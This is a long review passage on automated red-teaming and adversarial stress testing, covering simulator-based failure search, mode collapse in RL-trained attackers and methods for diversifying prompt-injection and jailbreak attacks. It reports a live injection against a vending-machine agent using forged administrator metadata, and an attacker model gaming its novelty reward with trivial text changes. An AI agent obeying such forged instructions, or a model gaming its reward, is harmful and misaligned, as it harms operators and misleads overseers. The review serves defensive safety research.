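Koren and colleagues tried the method on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, with four differences between the fast simulator and the accurate one. The table shows how many simulator steps it took to find a failure. In the "reusing the network" column, the adversary started with the network it had trained in the fast simulator.

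| What the cheap simulator simplified | Accurate steps, direct search | Accurate steps, new method | Accurate steps, reusing the network | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Numbers rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filtering of noisy sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
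| No model of the laser sensor | 135,000 | 6,330 | – | 100,000 |

The new method needed 5% to 44% as many accurate steps as a direct search, but it often needed more steps in total. In the third test it took 130,600 steps, counting both accurate and low-accuracy ones, so it saves time only if a low-accuracy step takes less than about a quarter as long as an accurate one. Reusing the network was faster in all three tests that allowed it, but in other trials a reused network found no failure where a fresh one did.

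A fifth test used DriveSim, an industrial simulator made by Nvidia. After 265,450 steps in a less accurate simulator, the method found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days. The car was still the simple one from the crosswalk experiments, not a commercial driving system. All five tests ended with a failure in the accurate simulator, so they provide little evidence of how well the rejection rule recognises false failures. No one reproduced the failures with a real car.

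OpenAI tested GPT-Red's attacks outside simulation on an agent that the company Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and places orders. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulated copy to practise on, and could see which tools the copy used. Its goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live agent, using invented metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July 2026.

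This is direct evidence that such attacks can work outside a simulator, but it comes from one agent and a simulation that closely matched it. OpenAI also doesn't report how many attacks worked on the copy but failed on the live agent. Software agents are probably an easy case because the copy can use the same kinds of messages and tools as the original, while a simulated car depends on models of tyres, weather and human behaviour.

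### What strict filters throw away

Each of these filters can discard a real failure. If Chen and colleagues' network wrongly places a situation outside the feasible region, the adversary learns to avoid it and testers never see the crash. The study of human driving classed T-shaped collisions as counter-intuitive, but drivers do hit each other side-on at junctions. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that starting from the less accurate simulator's crashes can hide failures that occur only in the accurate one.

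Filters for plausible behaviour are especially risky, because the most surprising finds are often implausible. A rule that opponents must play sensibly would have excluded the blocker that won by lying down and the Go adversary that played like a beginner. Real attackers don't have to write plausible conversations either. If an agent's output has mismatched brackets, the software that reads it breaks whether the agent was disobedient or confused.

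How strictly to define a failure depends on how the failures will be used. In training, the attacker learns a useless trick from each false success and the target learns a useless defence, so it makes sense to reject doubtful cases. Testers looking for unknown faults can accept more false alarms. They can keep the rejected runs, note which rule removed each one, and have a person examine a sample.

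## Why the search narrows to a few kinds of failure

Filters can ensure that the failures an adversary finds are real, but not that they differ from one another. In the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the original reward for adaptive stress testing produced the same kind of failure 25 times out of 25. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes this as the usual drawback of searches for individual failures, which tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Researchers call it mode collapse when a trained adversary narrows to a few strategies and keeps repeating them. Much of the cause is what the adversary is rewarded for.

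### Why repeating the best attack is optimal

Let π(a) be the probability that the adversary chooses attack a, and r(a) the chance that a succeeds. If a success earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward is

J(π) = π(a₁) r(a₁) + π(a₂) r(a₂) + …

The adversary's overall success rate is an average of its attacks' success rates, weighted by how often it uses each attack, so it can't be higher than the success rate of the best attack. The adversary reaches that maximum by using the best attack every time.

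Suppose one attack succeeds in 90% of attempts and another in 60%. An adversary that uses them equally often succeeds 75% of the time. Each percentage point of attempts moved from the second attack to the first adds 0.3 points to its success rate. Because J is linear in the probabilities of choosing each attack, this gain never shrinks, and the adversary does best by using only the stronger attack. The thousandth success with the same attack also gets the same reward as the first, although the testers learn almost nothing from it. If several attacks tie for best, any mixture of them is optimal, and so is using only one. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), which proposes a different objective for attackers, describes models trained on expected reward as collapsing to a single high-reward attack.

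The argument applies separately to each task, so the best policy could still use different attacks on different tasks. But one strategy often works on many tasks. In the prompt-injection contest, for example, the fake control panel succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

### What a penalty for straying changes

Developers usually train a language-model attacker with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the purpose is to keep the attacks close to natural language. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

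KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where π₀ is the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. To maximise J(π) − β KL(π‖π₀) while keeping the probabilities adding up to one, set the derivative for every attack equal to the same constant λ:

r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β = λ.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum therefore multiplies each attack's starting probability by exp(r/β), and then rescales.

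If the starting model uses the 90% strategy and the 60% strategy equally often, the ratio between them at the optimum is exp(0.3/β).

| β | Ratio of first strategy to second | First strategy's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% |
| 0.03 | 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 10 trillion | almost 100% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which proves the formula, concludes that the penalty rules out mode collapse because every attack the starting model might write keeps some probability. That is true, but at β = 0.01 testers would need about ten trillion attempts to see the second strategy once. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings, including weak penalties, the optimal policy is itself concentrated. A strong penalty also has a drawback.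 *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study of models that learn to plan, finds that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy in training, and that without it diversity keeps falling.

The strategy that takes over may not be the best one. If the starting model uses the strategy that succeeds 90% of the time in only 1% of its attempts, and the one that succeeds 60% of the time in the rest, then at β = 0.1 the better strategy ends up in only 17% of attempts. An attack the starting model would never write stays at zero, however well it would work.

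If both strategies succeed equally often, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for both and cancels out. The ideal policy then uses them in the same proportions as the starting model did, and those proportions may already be very uneven.

### How equally good strategies drift apart

In practice, training can make even an equal mix of strategies uneven, because each update relies on a small sample of attacks. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the attacker generates a group of attacks on the same task and the algorithm scores each one against the group's average. Suppose in a group of 16, ten attacks use strategy A and succeed, four use strategy B and succeed, and two fail. Every success gets the same positive score, but the update reinforces A through ten attacks and B through only four. The next group will probably contain more of A, even if A was more common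 in the first group only by chance.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a lead grows even without sampling noise. They consider a learner that chooses directly among outcomes and improves in infinitely small steps. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, and its advantage Aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

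d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ.

If an adversary chooses one strategy 50% of the time and another 30% of the time, and these two always succeed while all others fail, the average reward is 0.8. Both advantages are then 0.2, and the right-hand side is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. The more common strategy pulls further ahead even though the two are equally good. If their probabilities were exactly equal, the right-hand side would be zero, but any small disturbance would break the tie. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their equation leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the adversary back towards its starting mix, so their conclusion best fits training without a penalty.

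In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated the effect of sampling. The paper is about models that solve mathematics problems, but the simulation is abstract. A policy chooses among 300 responses, two sets of which earn a reward of 1. When the two sets began with equal probability, their probabilities diverged during training, generally further with groups of 8 samples than with groups of 32. With unlimited samples, they would have stayed equal.

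Li and colleagues then made 900 runs with a KL penalty of 0.01 or 0.05, in some of which one set started smaller. In 832 runs, one set became so rare within 1,000 steps that its expected number of samples per group fell below one. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered over the next 200 updates. A strategy that isn't sampled can't earn a reward, so nothing in the sample makes it more common again. These percentages may not apply to real attackers, because the simulated responses are unrelated, whereas an update that favours one attack in a real language model also makes similar attacks more likely.

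### Repetition in trained attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example, from tests of a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Without extra training, the attacking model wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew replies that a classifier judged offensive. The attacker was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty to stop it collapsing to a single question. At the weakest of three penalties, more than 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked. At the strongest penalty, its questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers.

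Slingshot learned to write short, forceful commands that read like instructions to a computer program, although Nellessen and Kachman had expected elaborate persuasion. Separate training runs produced variants of the same approach, including one that added a string of approving business phrases after the command. Nellessen and Kachman also compared an attacker that could send up to three messages with one that could send a single, longer message. Their success rates peaked at similar levels in training, 77.4% and 73.1% of attempts, and the single-message attacker wrote similarly short messages despite the extra room. The evidence for convergence comes from Nellessen and Kachman's reading of the transcripts, since they did not measure diversity.

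In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured this narrowing. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that tried to get the defender, a smaller chatbot called Phi-4-mini, to comply with harmful requests. At each training step, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests. It received a reward of 1 for each attack that a classifier judged successful and 0 otherwise. After every two attacker updates, Tava trained the defender to refuse the attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

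To track diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every update. An embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between the attacks on request b after u updates. Attack Diversity Retention is then

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where both sums run over the requests. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's. Before training, Tava set 0.75, a loss of a quarter of the spread, as the threshold for reduced diversity.

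At the final check, the three runs had values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The attacker had meanwhile become much more effective against the original defender. The share of the 26 requests on which its first attack succeeded rose from 4% to 85% in one run, from 0% to 58% in another, and from 0% to 77% in the third.

Diversity rose before it declined. In the first run, it reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates. A tester who had stopped at that point would have concluded that training makes attacks more varied. At the checks after four and eight rounds, no run had yet met Tava's full criterion, which required the entire 95% confidence interval to be below 0.75.

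Part of the fall is due to the attacks growing to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, since longer attacks sit closer together in the embedding even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values were higher, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, with intervals that extended above 0.75. The share of successes that presented the request as fiction or a thought experiment also rose, from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

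Both models are small by current standards. All three runs share the same 26 requests, so their close agreement is weak evidence about other requests. Tava also chose to end training after seeing that all three runs had fallen below the threshold, though the budget was also a factor. Diversity fluctuated (in the first run it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping at a low point can exaggerate the decline.

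In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the step at which the narrowing begins. In all 72 attacker updates from the three runs, the successful attacks were more similar to each other than the attacker's valid attacks as a whole. Starting with the first, each update therefore rewarded a narrower set of attacks than the attacker had written.

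Tava also trained new attackers, including one trained against a fixed defender, and all of them narrowed their search. Attacks that most resembled a successful attack from the previous step were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that most resembled a failed one. In the new run with a defender that kept learning, the most common four-word opening appeared in at most 16% of attacks between steps 7 and 11, but in 83% to 88% of those in the last four steps. Late in that run, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

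The attacker thus almost entirely abandoned alternatives that still worked in half of all attempts, in favor of attacks with a ten-point advantage. The exponential formula predicts this when the penalty is weak, as it was in Tava (β = 0.005). The formula does not apply exactly, because GRPO rescales the rewards. Tava also didn't measure whether each update made particular attacks more probable, and trained only one attacker under each set of conditions, so this explanation remains an inference.

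### More successful attacks can make worse training data

A developer who wants attacks for training might accept repetitive ones if more of them succeed. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more successful attacker produces a safer agent. It compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published methods that use reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompt injections.

PISmith and RL-Hammer each attacked agents on 560 pairs of tasks, each made up of a user's legitimate task and the task an attacker wants done instead. The agents ran on Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, and each attacker trained for 250 steps. He and colleagues kept every injection that worked at any point. On Qwen, PISmith compromised 68.75% of the pairs at least once and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer compromised 33.39% and produced 4,282. The gap was much smaller on Llama, where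 PISmith compromised 27.32% of the pairs and RL-Hammer 25.18%.

They then trained each agent on each collection in two ways. Supervised training taught the agent to act as it would have without the injection, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They tested the agents on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark, using three attacks the agents had not encountered. One was a fixed set of injections that imitate the markers separating messages in a chat. The other two were automated searches that made about 250 attempts on each pair. The table gives the share of the 40 pairs on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

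| Agent and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |

PISmith's attacks left the agent easier to break in three of the four settings. But with only 40 pairs, each pair counts for 2.5 points, so the difference in each of the last three rows is just one or two pairs. Only the first difference, 19 pairs against 11, is large, and even that could be partly due to chance. The results show that a higher success rate in training doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they don't show that it usually makes the defence worse.

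The first row has another possible explanation. An agent that is less likely to follow any instructions is harder to hijack, and the Qwen agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8% for the one trained on PISmith's. But the Llama agents don't fit this explanation, because after reinforcement learning, the one trained on PISmith's attacks completed fewer ordinary tasks and was still slightly easier to break.

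He et al. suspect that PISmith used the same few strategies on more tasks. Both methods encourage variety in the text of the attacks, but not in how they mislead the agent. PISmith rewards unpredictable wording, and cuts that reward once its attacks succeed often enough. RL-Hammer can reward differences between attacks, but its attacker learned to collect the reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text at the start.

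To look beneath the wording, He and colleagues used the Explainability Score, which measures how well the strategies in a collection of attacks account for a new attack. They calculated it in four steps:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns the explanations into lists of numbers, and an algorithm finds a small dictionary of basic strategies that can be combined, a few at a time, to reproduce them.
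3. For a new injection, the algorithm picks out the basic strategies that come closest to reproducing its explanation.
4. A second language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely those strategies explain the new injection, and the researchers rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1.

A score near 1 means the new attack uses familiar strategies, even if its wording is new. A score near 0 means the collection contains nothing like it.

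They rebuilt the dictionary every 25 training steps from all the successes so far, and scored the fixed set of chat-imitating injections each time. The score would keep rising if an attacker kept finding relevant strategies. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after the first 50 steps. Higher scores were possible, since an attacker that He and colleagues rewarded for unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama.

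A growing collection can't lose strategies, so PISmith's downward drift must come from how the dictionary represents them. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowded out the rarer ones. The score also depends on the judgement of two language models and, in this test, on one family of attacks. The score supports the claim that both attackers became repetitive, but doesn't prove that repetition explains the gap of eight task pairs.

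### When repetition does no harm

For some purposes, one kind of failure is enough. If an agent must never send a user's files to a stranger, one genuine case shows that it doesn't meet the requirement. A real attacker also needs only one attack that works, so a repetitive adversary can still show how easily somebody could exploit a particular weakness. A narrow search is also enough for testers who want to find only the most likely failure.

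That answer can leave out a failure that is almost as likely, as the three-step example shows. Each step has a disturbance of size 0, 1 or 2, and the system fails if they total 3 or more. The most likely failing paths have one disturbance of each size, and these six orderings together account for 79% of the total failure probability. The path with three disturbances of size 1 accounts for another 12% and is 90% as likely as any one of those six. But a search that works perfectly never returns it, however often testers run the search, because each of the six is more likely.

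The formula for the KL penalty shows what this search lacks. The penalty can be split into two parts:

−KL(π‖p) = E[log p] + H(π),

where p is the probability of each path in real use, E is the average over the paths the adversary chooses, and H is the entropy of its policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. Adaptive stress testing rewards the adversary with log p but not with H. If the reward included both, the optimum would multiply the probability of every failing path by the same factor, exp(R_E), where R_E is the reward for a failure. The failures would keep their real proportions, and three mild disturbances would make up 12% of them. Without H, they make up none.

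Engineers can find the second kind of failure by repairing the first. In the example, every failing path except the one with three mild disturbances contains a disturbance of size 2. If engineers make the system immune to disturbances of that size, the failure rate drops from one run in 163 to about one in 1,370, and the next search returns the three mild disturbances. This works well when repairs are quick and there are few failures. But each search reveals only one kind of failure, and for a language-model agent, each round means training both the attacker and the agent again.

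## Methods that make the search find different failures

Testers can push the adversary toward new failures, as a repair would, without changing the system under test. They can stop rewarding the adversary for failures it has already found, or give it other systems to attack. Methods that change the reward need a rule for deciding when two failures are different, and an adversary can learn to satisfy that rule with minor variations of the same failure.

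### Excluding what earlier searches found

The simplest rule is to pay nothing for an old failure. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, used it on the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice-hockey game NHL 26. Their adversary is a forward who faces the goalkeeper alone, using the same buttons and sticks as a human player. The method has four steps:

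1. Train a forward until it scores in 90% of attempts or stops improving.
2. Let it score 100 goals, and record the average position of its shots and its most common type of shot.
3. Train a new forward from scratch, with no reward for that type of shot within two metres of that position.
4. Repeat, adding each new strategy to the list unless it scores less than 10% of the time.

In 20 separate training runs without the exclusion rule, the forwards learned only two strategies. Nine learned a snapshot from the left, and eleven learned a backhand from the right. A run that trained ten forwards with the rule found both of these strategies and eight others in 14 hours on one computer. A longer run trained 30 forwards in 48 hours and kept 19 strategies, but only three of those came from the last 11 forwards.

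Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the game's developers, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an outdated version of the game, in which those exploits still worked. The match is good evidence that the method finds real exploits, but not that it finds exploits people miss. Some of the other strategies may be ways of scoring the designers intended, and a person still has to judge which ones are.

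A forward can evade the rule because the list stores only the average position of its shots. One forward learned to shoot from either of two places, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots fell outside the excluded circle, so later forwards could still earn rewards for those shots. If a forward divided its shots equally between two places more than four metres apart, the circle would lie between them and exclude neither, so the next forward could copy it completely. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters instead of averaging them, which would solve this problem, but a forward could still take the same shot from just outside a circle.

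### Searching for likely and varied failures together

Instead of a fixed boundary, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, make variety a second goal of the search. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, doesn't train an adversary. It evolves starting scenarios, such as the positions of the parked cars around an agent that has to park. A small neural network, trained on logs from the agent's own training, estimates s(e), the chance that the agent fails in scenario e. The search tries to maximise two quantities:

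s(e) and Div(e, E),

where E is the set of scenarios selected so far and Div measures how far e is from them.

The scenario most likely to cause a failure is rarely also the most unusual. The search therefore keeps a Pareto front, the scenarios for which any alternative that is better in one respect is worse in the other. When the front stops improving, the program adds one scenario from it to E and starts a new search. In the main experiment, it added the scenario at the knee point, beyond which a small gain in one quantity requires a large loss in the other. Running the selected scenarios in the simulator then shows which ones actually cause failures.

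Bartlett and colleagues compared INDAGO-Nexus with an earlier tool, INDAGO, which maximises s(e) alone. They ran each tool 50 times and grouped the failures by the path the agent took. In the median run, INDAGO-Nexus found more kinds of failure than INDAGO in a self-driving agent (5.5 compared with 3) and a parking agent (7 compared with 5). For a walking humanoid, both tools found one kind. The driving result varied a great deal from run to run, with an interquartile range of 6. In the parking tests, INDAGO-Nexus found more kinds of failure but fewer failures in total, 10 compared with 14.5.

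The search favours varied scenarios, but different failures are counted by the agent's paths. Moving a parked car at the far end of the lot makes a scenario differ more from earlier ones, even if the agent still hits the same neighbouring car in the same way. In the driving tests, INDAGO-Nexus's failing scenarios were slightly less varied than INDAGO's, but its failing paths were much more varied, so more varied scenarios can't explain its advantage there.

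The choice of scenario from the front also affects how many kinds of failure the search finds, but the better choice depended on the agent. For the parking agent, the knee point gave about 7 kinds of failure, while the scenario with the highest s(e) gave 3 or 4. Bartlett and colleagues recommend the knee point, but for the driving agent it gave 5 to 5.5 kinds, while the scenario with the highest s(e) gave 6.

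### Novelty bonuses for text

Positions on a rink or in a car park have obvious distances between them, but sentences do not. In 2024, *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* addressed this by adding two kinds of term to an attacker's usual reward:

R(y) − β KL(π‖π₀) − λ log π(x) + Σ λᵢBᵢ(x).

R(y) measures how harmful the target's reply is, and the KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. The term −λ log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which is larger for an attack x that the attacker was unlikely to write. Each Bᵢ rewards an attack for being unlike earlier ones. One counts the word sequences it shares with all previous attempts, and the other compares their meanings using embeddings. Both rewards fall as an attack is repeated, so the attacker eventually gets a higher reward by writing something else.

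The entropy bonus alone changes the ideal policy to

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)^(β/(β+λ)) exp(r(a)/(β+λ)),

where r(a) is again the chance that attack a succeeds. In the earlier example of two equally common strategies that succeed 90% and 60% of the time, with β = 0.1, setting λ to 0.1 as well lowers the better strategy's share from 95% of attempts to 82%. The bonus also weakens the influence of the starting model. If that model uses the better strategy in only 1% of attempts, the strategy's final share rises from 17% to 31%.

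In practice the bonus rewards variety in text rather than in strategy, so an attacker can earn it by choosing at random among a thousand phrasings of one trick. In the paper's experiments, more randomness did little to widen the range of effective attacks, so the method adds the novelty terms.

In the simplest test, the attacker and the target were both GPT-2 models with 137 million parameters. The attacker added a few words to the start of a film review to make the target continue it with something toxic. It succeeded about as often as an attacker trained without the new terms, and its attacks were more varied. Against models trained to follow instructions, its attacks were more varied and also succeeded more often. However, the experiments measured variety by shared word sequences and by distance between embeddings, which are also what the bonuses rewarded. The results show that the attacker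 learned to earn the bonuses without losing effectiveness, but they don't show that it found more kinds of weakness.

An attacker can vary its prompts without finding different failures by rewording a trick or adding irrelevant text, as RL-Hammer's attacker did. Rewarding variety in the target's replies has a similar problem, because a target can give many different toxic answers to nearly the same question. An earlier method that rewarded this variety produced much less varied attacks than those trained with the novelty terms.

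### Deciding on the goals before the attacks

Testers can also assign the attacker's goals instead of letting it choose them. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues had a language model write a varied list of goals, each with its own way of grading success. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to pursue whichever goal it was given. The attacker saw its previous attempts and received a higher reward for attacks that differed from them.

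*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division for agents with tools. For each broad risk, such as leaking private information, a language model lists specific outcomes based on the agent's tools, such as leaking a password or a social security number. It then writes test cases for each outcome one at a time, with the earlier ones in its prompt. Each new case must involve a different sequence of tool calls or a different source of danger. For example, a user might ask the agent to email a social security number to a friend, or the request for the number might be in an email the agent reads.

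Compared with simpler prompting, this produced about 2.5 times as many kinds of outcome and twice as many sequences of tool calls. A second model then rewrites the test cases as attacks. Its training reward includes points for keeping the original risk, tool calls, outcome and intent, because otherwise the model could turn a hard case into an easy one that it can already win.

The plan guarantees a variety of harms, but one weakness can lead to all of them. The rewriting model chooses from a library of known strategies, such as claiming urgency or authority, and its reward doesn't depend on choosing a new one. If claiming urgency works for passwords, the model can use it for bank details too, and the testers will have found two outcomes of the same fault.

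### Keeping the best attack in every category

An archive prevents a strong attack from displacing weaker ones of other kinds. Testers divide the archive into a grid, with one cell for each combination of, say, type of harm and style of attack. A new attack competes only with the one already in its cell. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) used such a grid to search for attacks on language models whose training had finished.

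Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, combine a grid with self-play between an attacker and a chatbot. They take ten attack styles from *Rainbow Teaming* and cross them with 12 types of risk, which gives 120 cells. Before writing each attack, the attacker names the cell it is aiming for. Their archive stores many successful attacks per cell, and the attacker earns a reward for making the cells more evenly filled:

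R_div(x) = max(0, [H(with x) − H(now)] / [largest possible gain in H from one attack]).

H is the entropy of the archive, which is highest when every cell holds the same number of attacks. Suppose three cells hold six, three and one attacks. A new attack gets a reward of 1 if it falls in the cell with one attack, 0.19 in the cell with three, and 0 in the cell with six. Each new attack changes H less as the archive grows, so dividing by the largest possible gain in H keeps the reward from shrinking.

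When the attacker had the grid but no coverage reward, its successful attacks filled about 35% of the cells. With the reward, they eventually filled all of them. Telling another attacker about the grid without rewarding its use made almost no difference to how well its opponent learned to resist attacks.

The benefit to the chatbot is less certain. On 2,000 adversarial requests, the chatbot answered 15.0% unsafely when its opponent had trained without the coverage reward and 6.8% when its opponent had trained with it. The judge in this test had also supplied the training reward. Under the same judge, a chatbot trained with MAGIC, an earlier self-play method, answered 19.8% unsafely. When Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, the figures were 25.7% for DACE and 26.2% for MAGIC. With WildGuard as the judge, the figures were 25.7% and 46.7%.

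The evidence that variety helped the attacker is stronger. DACE's attacker succeeded on an average of 67.7% of requests against four models it had not trained on, as judged by GPT-4o. MAGIC's attacker had fallen to 14.3% by the end of its training, below the 33.5% of an untrained model. DACE also changes the chatbot's training by replaying old attacks, so the coverage reward may not account for the whole difference.

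An attacker could exploit the coverage reward by naming an empty cell and then writing a familiar attack. To check for this, Yu and colleagues used a separate classifier to label 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. Both labels matched the attacker's for 94% to 96% of the attacks, and the mismatched attacks earned no more coverage reward than the others, so this attacker was evidently not exploiting the reward much.

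The attacker has two legitimate ways to earn the reward without finding a new weakness. It can use the same trick for several types of risk, filling a cell each time. It can also repeatedly attack a cell that the target always defends. Each unsuccessful attack earns half the coverage reward, and the cell stays empty because only successful attacks enter the archive, so the attacker can keep earning that reward. The separate reward for success limits the incentive to do this.

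### Paying only for attacks that known strategies don't explain

PIPETTE's reward looks for novelty in how an attack diverts the agent, instead of in its wording or subject. For each attack, He and colleagues calculate

r = success × (1 − ES),

where success is 1 or 0 and ES is the Explainability Score, which is high when strategies already in the collection account for the attack. A successful attack with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, so the attacker can't profit from gibberish that no strategy explains. This reward has half the weight of the ordinary reward for success, so a familiar attack that works is still worth something.

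With a fixed dictionary of known strategies, the attacker could find one missing strategy and repeat it forever. It could also cycle back to old attacks if the dictionary covered only recent ones. To prevent both, He and colleagues rebuild the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the earlier records and adding new ones only if their scores are below 0.5. The threshold stops thousands of near-copies from crowding out rare strategies.

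The resulting collection explained the unseen chat-imitating attacks much better than RL-Hammer's or PISmith's and produced safer agents. The table shows how many of the 40 test pairs the most successful of three unseen attacks could still break.

| Agent and training | Trained on attacks from the better of RL-Hammer and PISmith | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 8 |
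| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 4 |
| Llama, supervised | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen, supervised | 5 | 1 |

Each difference is only a few pairs, but all four are in the same direction. In three of the four settings, agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks completed more ordinary tasks than agents trained on either rival's attacks. In the fourth, they were within about one percentage point of the best, so the agents did not become safer by doing less.

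The reward may not fully explain why PIPETTE's attacks were more varied. At each step, PIPETTE made six attempts on each of 12 task pairs, while the other methods made 16 or 32 attempts on each of four. Over 250 steps, it went through the 560 training pairs about five times, and the others went through them less than twice. Training on more tasks could itself lead to more varied attacks.

The grading instructions also let an attacker get most of the novelty reward for a largely familiar attack. The grader divides a strategy into components and gives essential ones twice the weight of minor ones. Suppose an attack combines a familiar essential component with an unfamiliar minor one. Known strategies then cover two-thirds of the weight, which the instructions convert to 2 out of 5, or a score of 0.25. The attack gets 75% of the novelty reward, even though the new component may be trivial. That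 component should stop earning the reward once it enters the dictionary, but the attacker can then add another. He and colleagues have not checked the grader against human judgements, so nobody knows how often this happens.

### Training against many targets

Developers can vary the target without changing the reward. In early experiments on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues used self-play with a single defending model, and the attacker often collapsed to a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, gave the attacker an incentive to find each one's weaknesses.

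Let r_k(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds against target k, with K targets used equally often. An attacker that always uses the same attack can achieve at most

max over a of (1/K) Σ r_k(a),

while one that chooses the best attack for each target achieves

(1/K) Σ [max over a of r_k(a)].

The second expression is never smaller than the first. Suppose there are two targets. One attack works 90% of the time on the first and 10% on the second, another does the reverse, and a third works 60% of the time on both. The best single attack succeeds 60% of the time, while choosing the best attack for each target raises that to 90%. The attacker can make this choice only if it can tell the targets apart, which GPT-Red can do by querying them.

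Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine fixed models, then trying the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many attacks worked on more than one model, but some didn't, which they interpret as a sign that the attacker had adapted to each model. But an attack on a weak model could also fail on a strong one without being specialised, and even a good attack doesn't succeed every time. The published comparison also has no matching test of an attacker trained against only one model, so it doesn't show how much variety the other eight added.

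This method has no novelty score to exploit, but the attacker can still repeat itself. If some attack works 95% of the time on both targets in the example, the attacker does best by using it every time. Even when tailoring attacks to each target works better, the attacker needs only one attack per target for each task. A larger group of targets helps only if their weaknesses differ, and successive models from one developer may share many weaknesses.

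### What each method counts as a different failure

For an engineer, two failures are different if they need different repairs. Most of these methods define difference by something easier to measure, so they can count one fault as several or several faults as one.

| What has to differ | Where the rule applies | One fault counted as two | Two faults counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Novelty bonuses | An attacker rewords a trick | Two tricks use similar sentences |
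| Position, scenario or path | NHL 26, INDAGO-Nexus | A car ignores pedestrians on the left and on the right | Late braking and a sensor error lead to the same crash |
| Category | Goal lists, archives | Urgency works for passwords and for payments | Two tricks fall into the same cell |
| Explanation of the attack | PIPETTE | The grader takes decoration for a new strategy | The explanations leave out the detail that matters |

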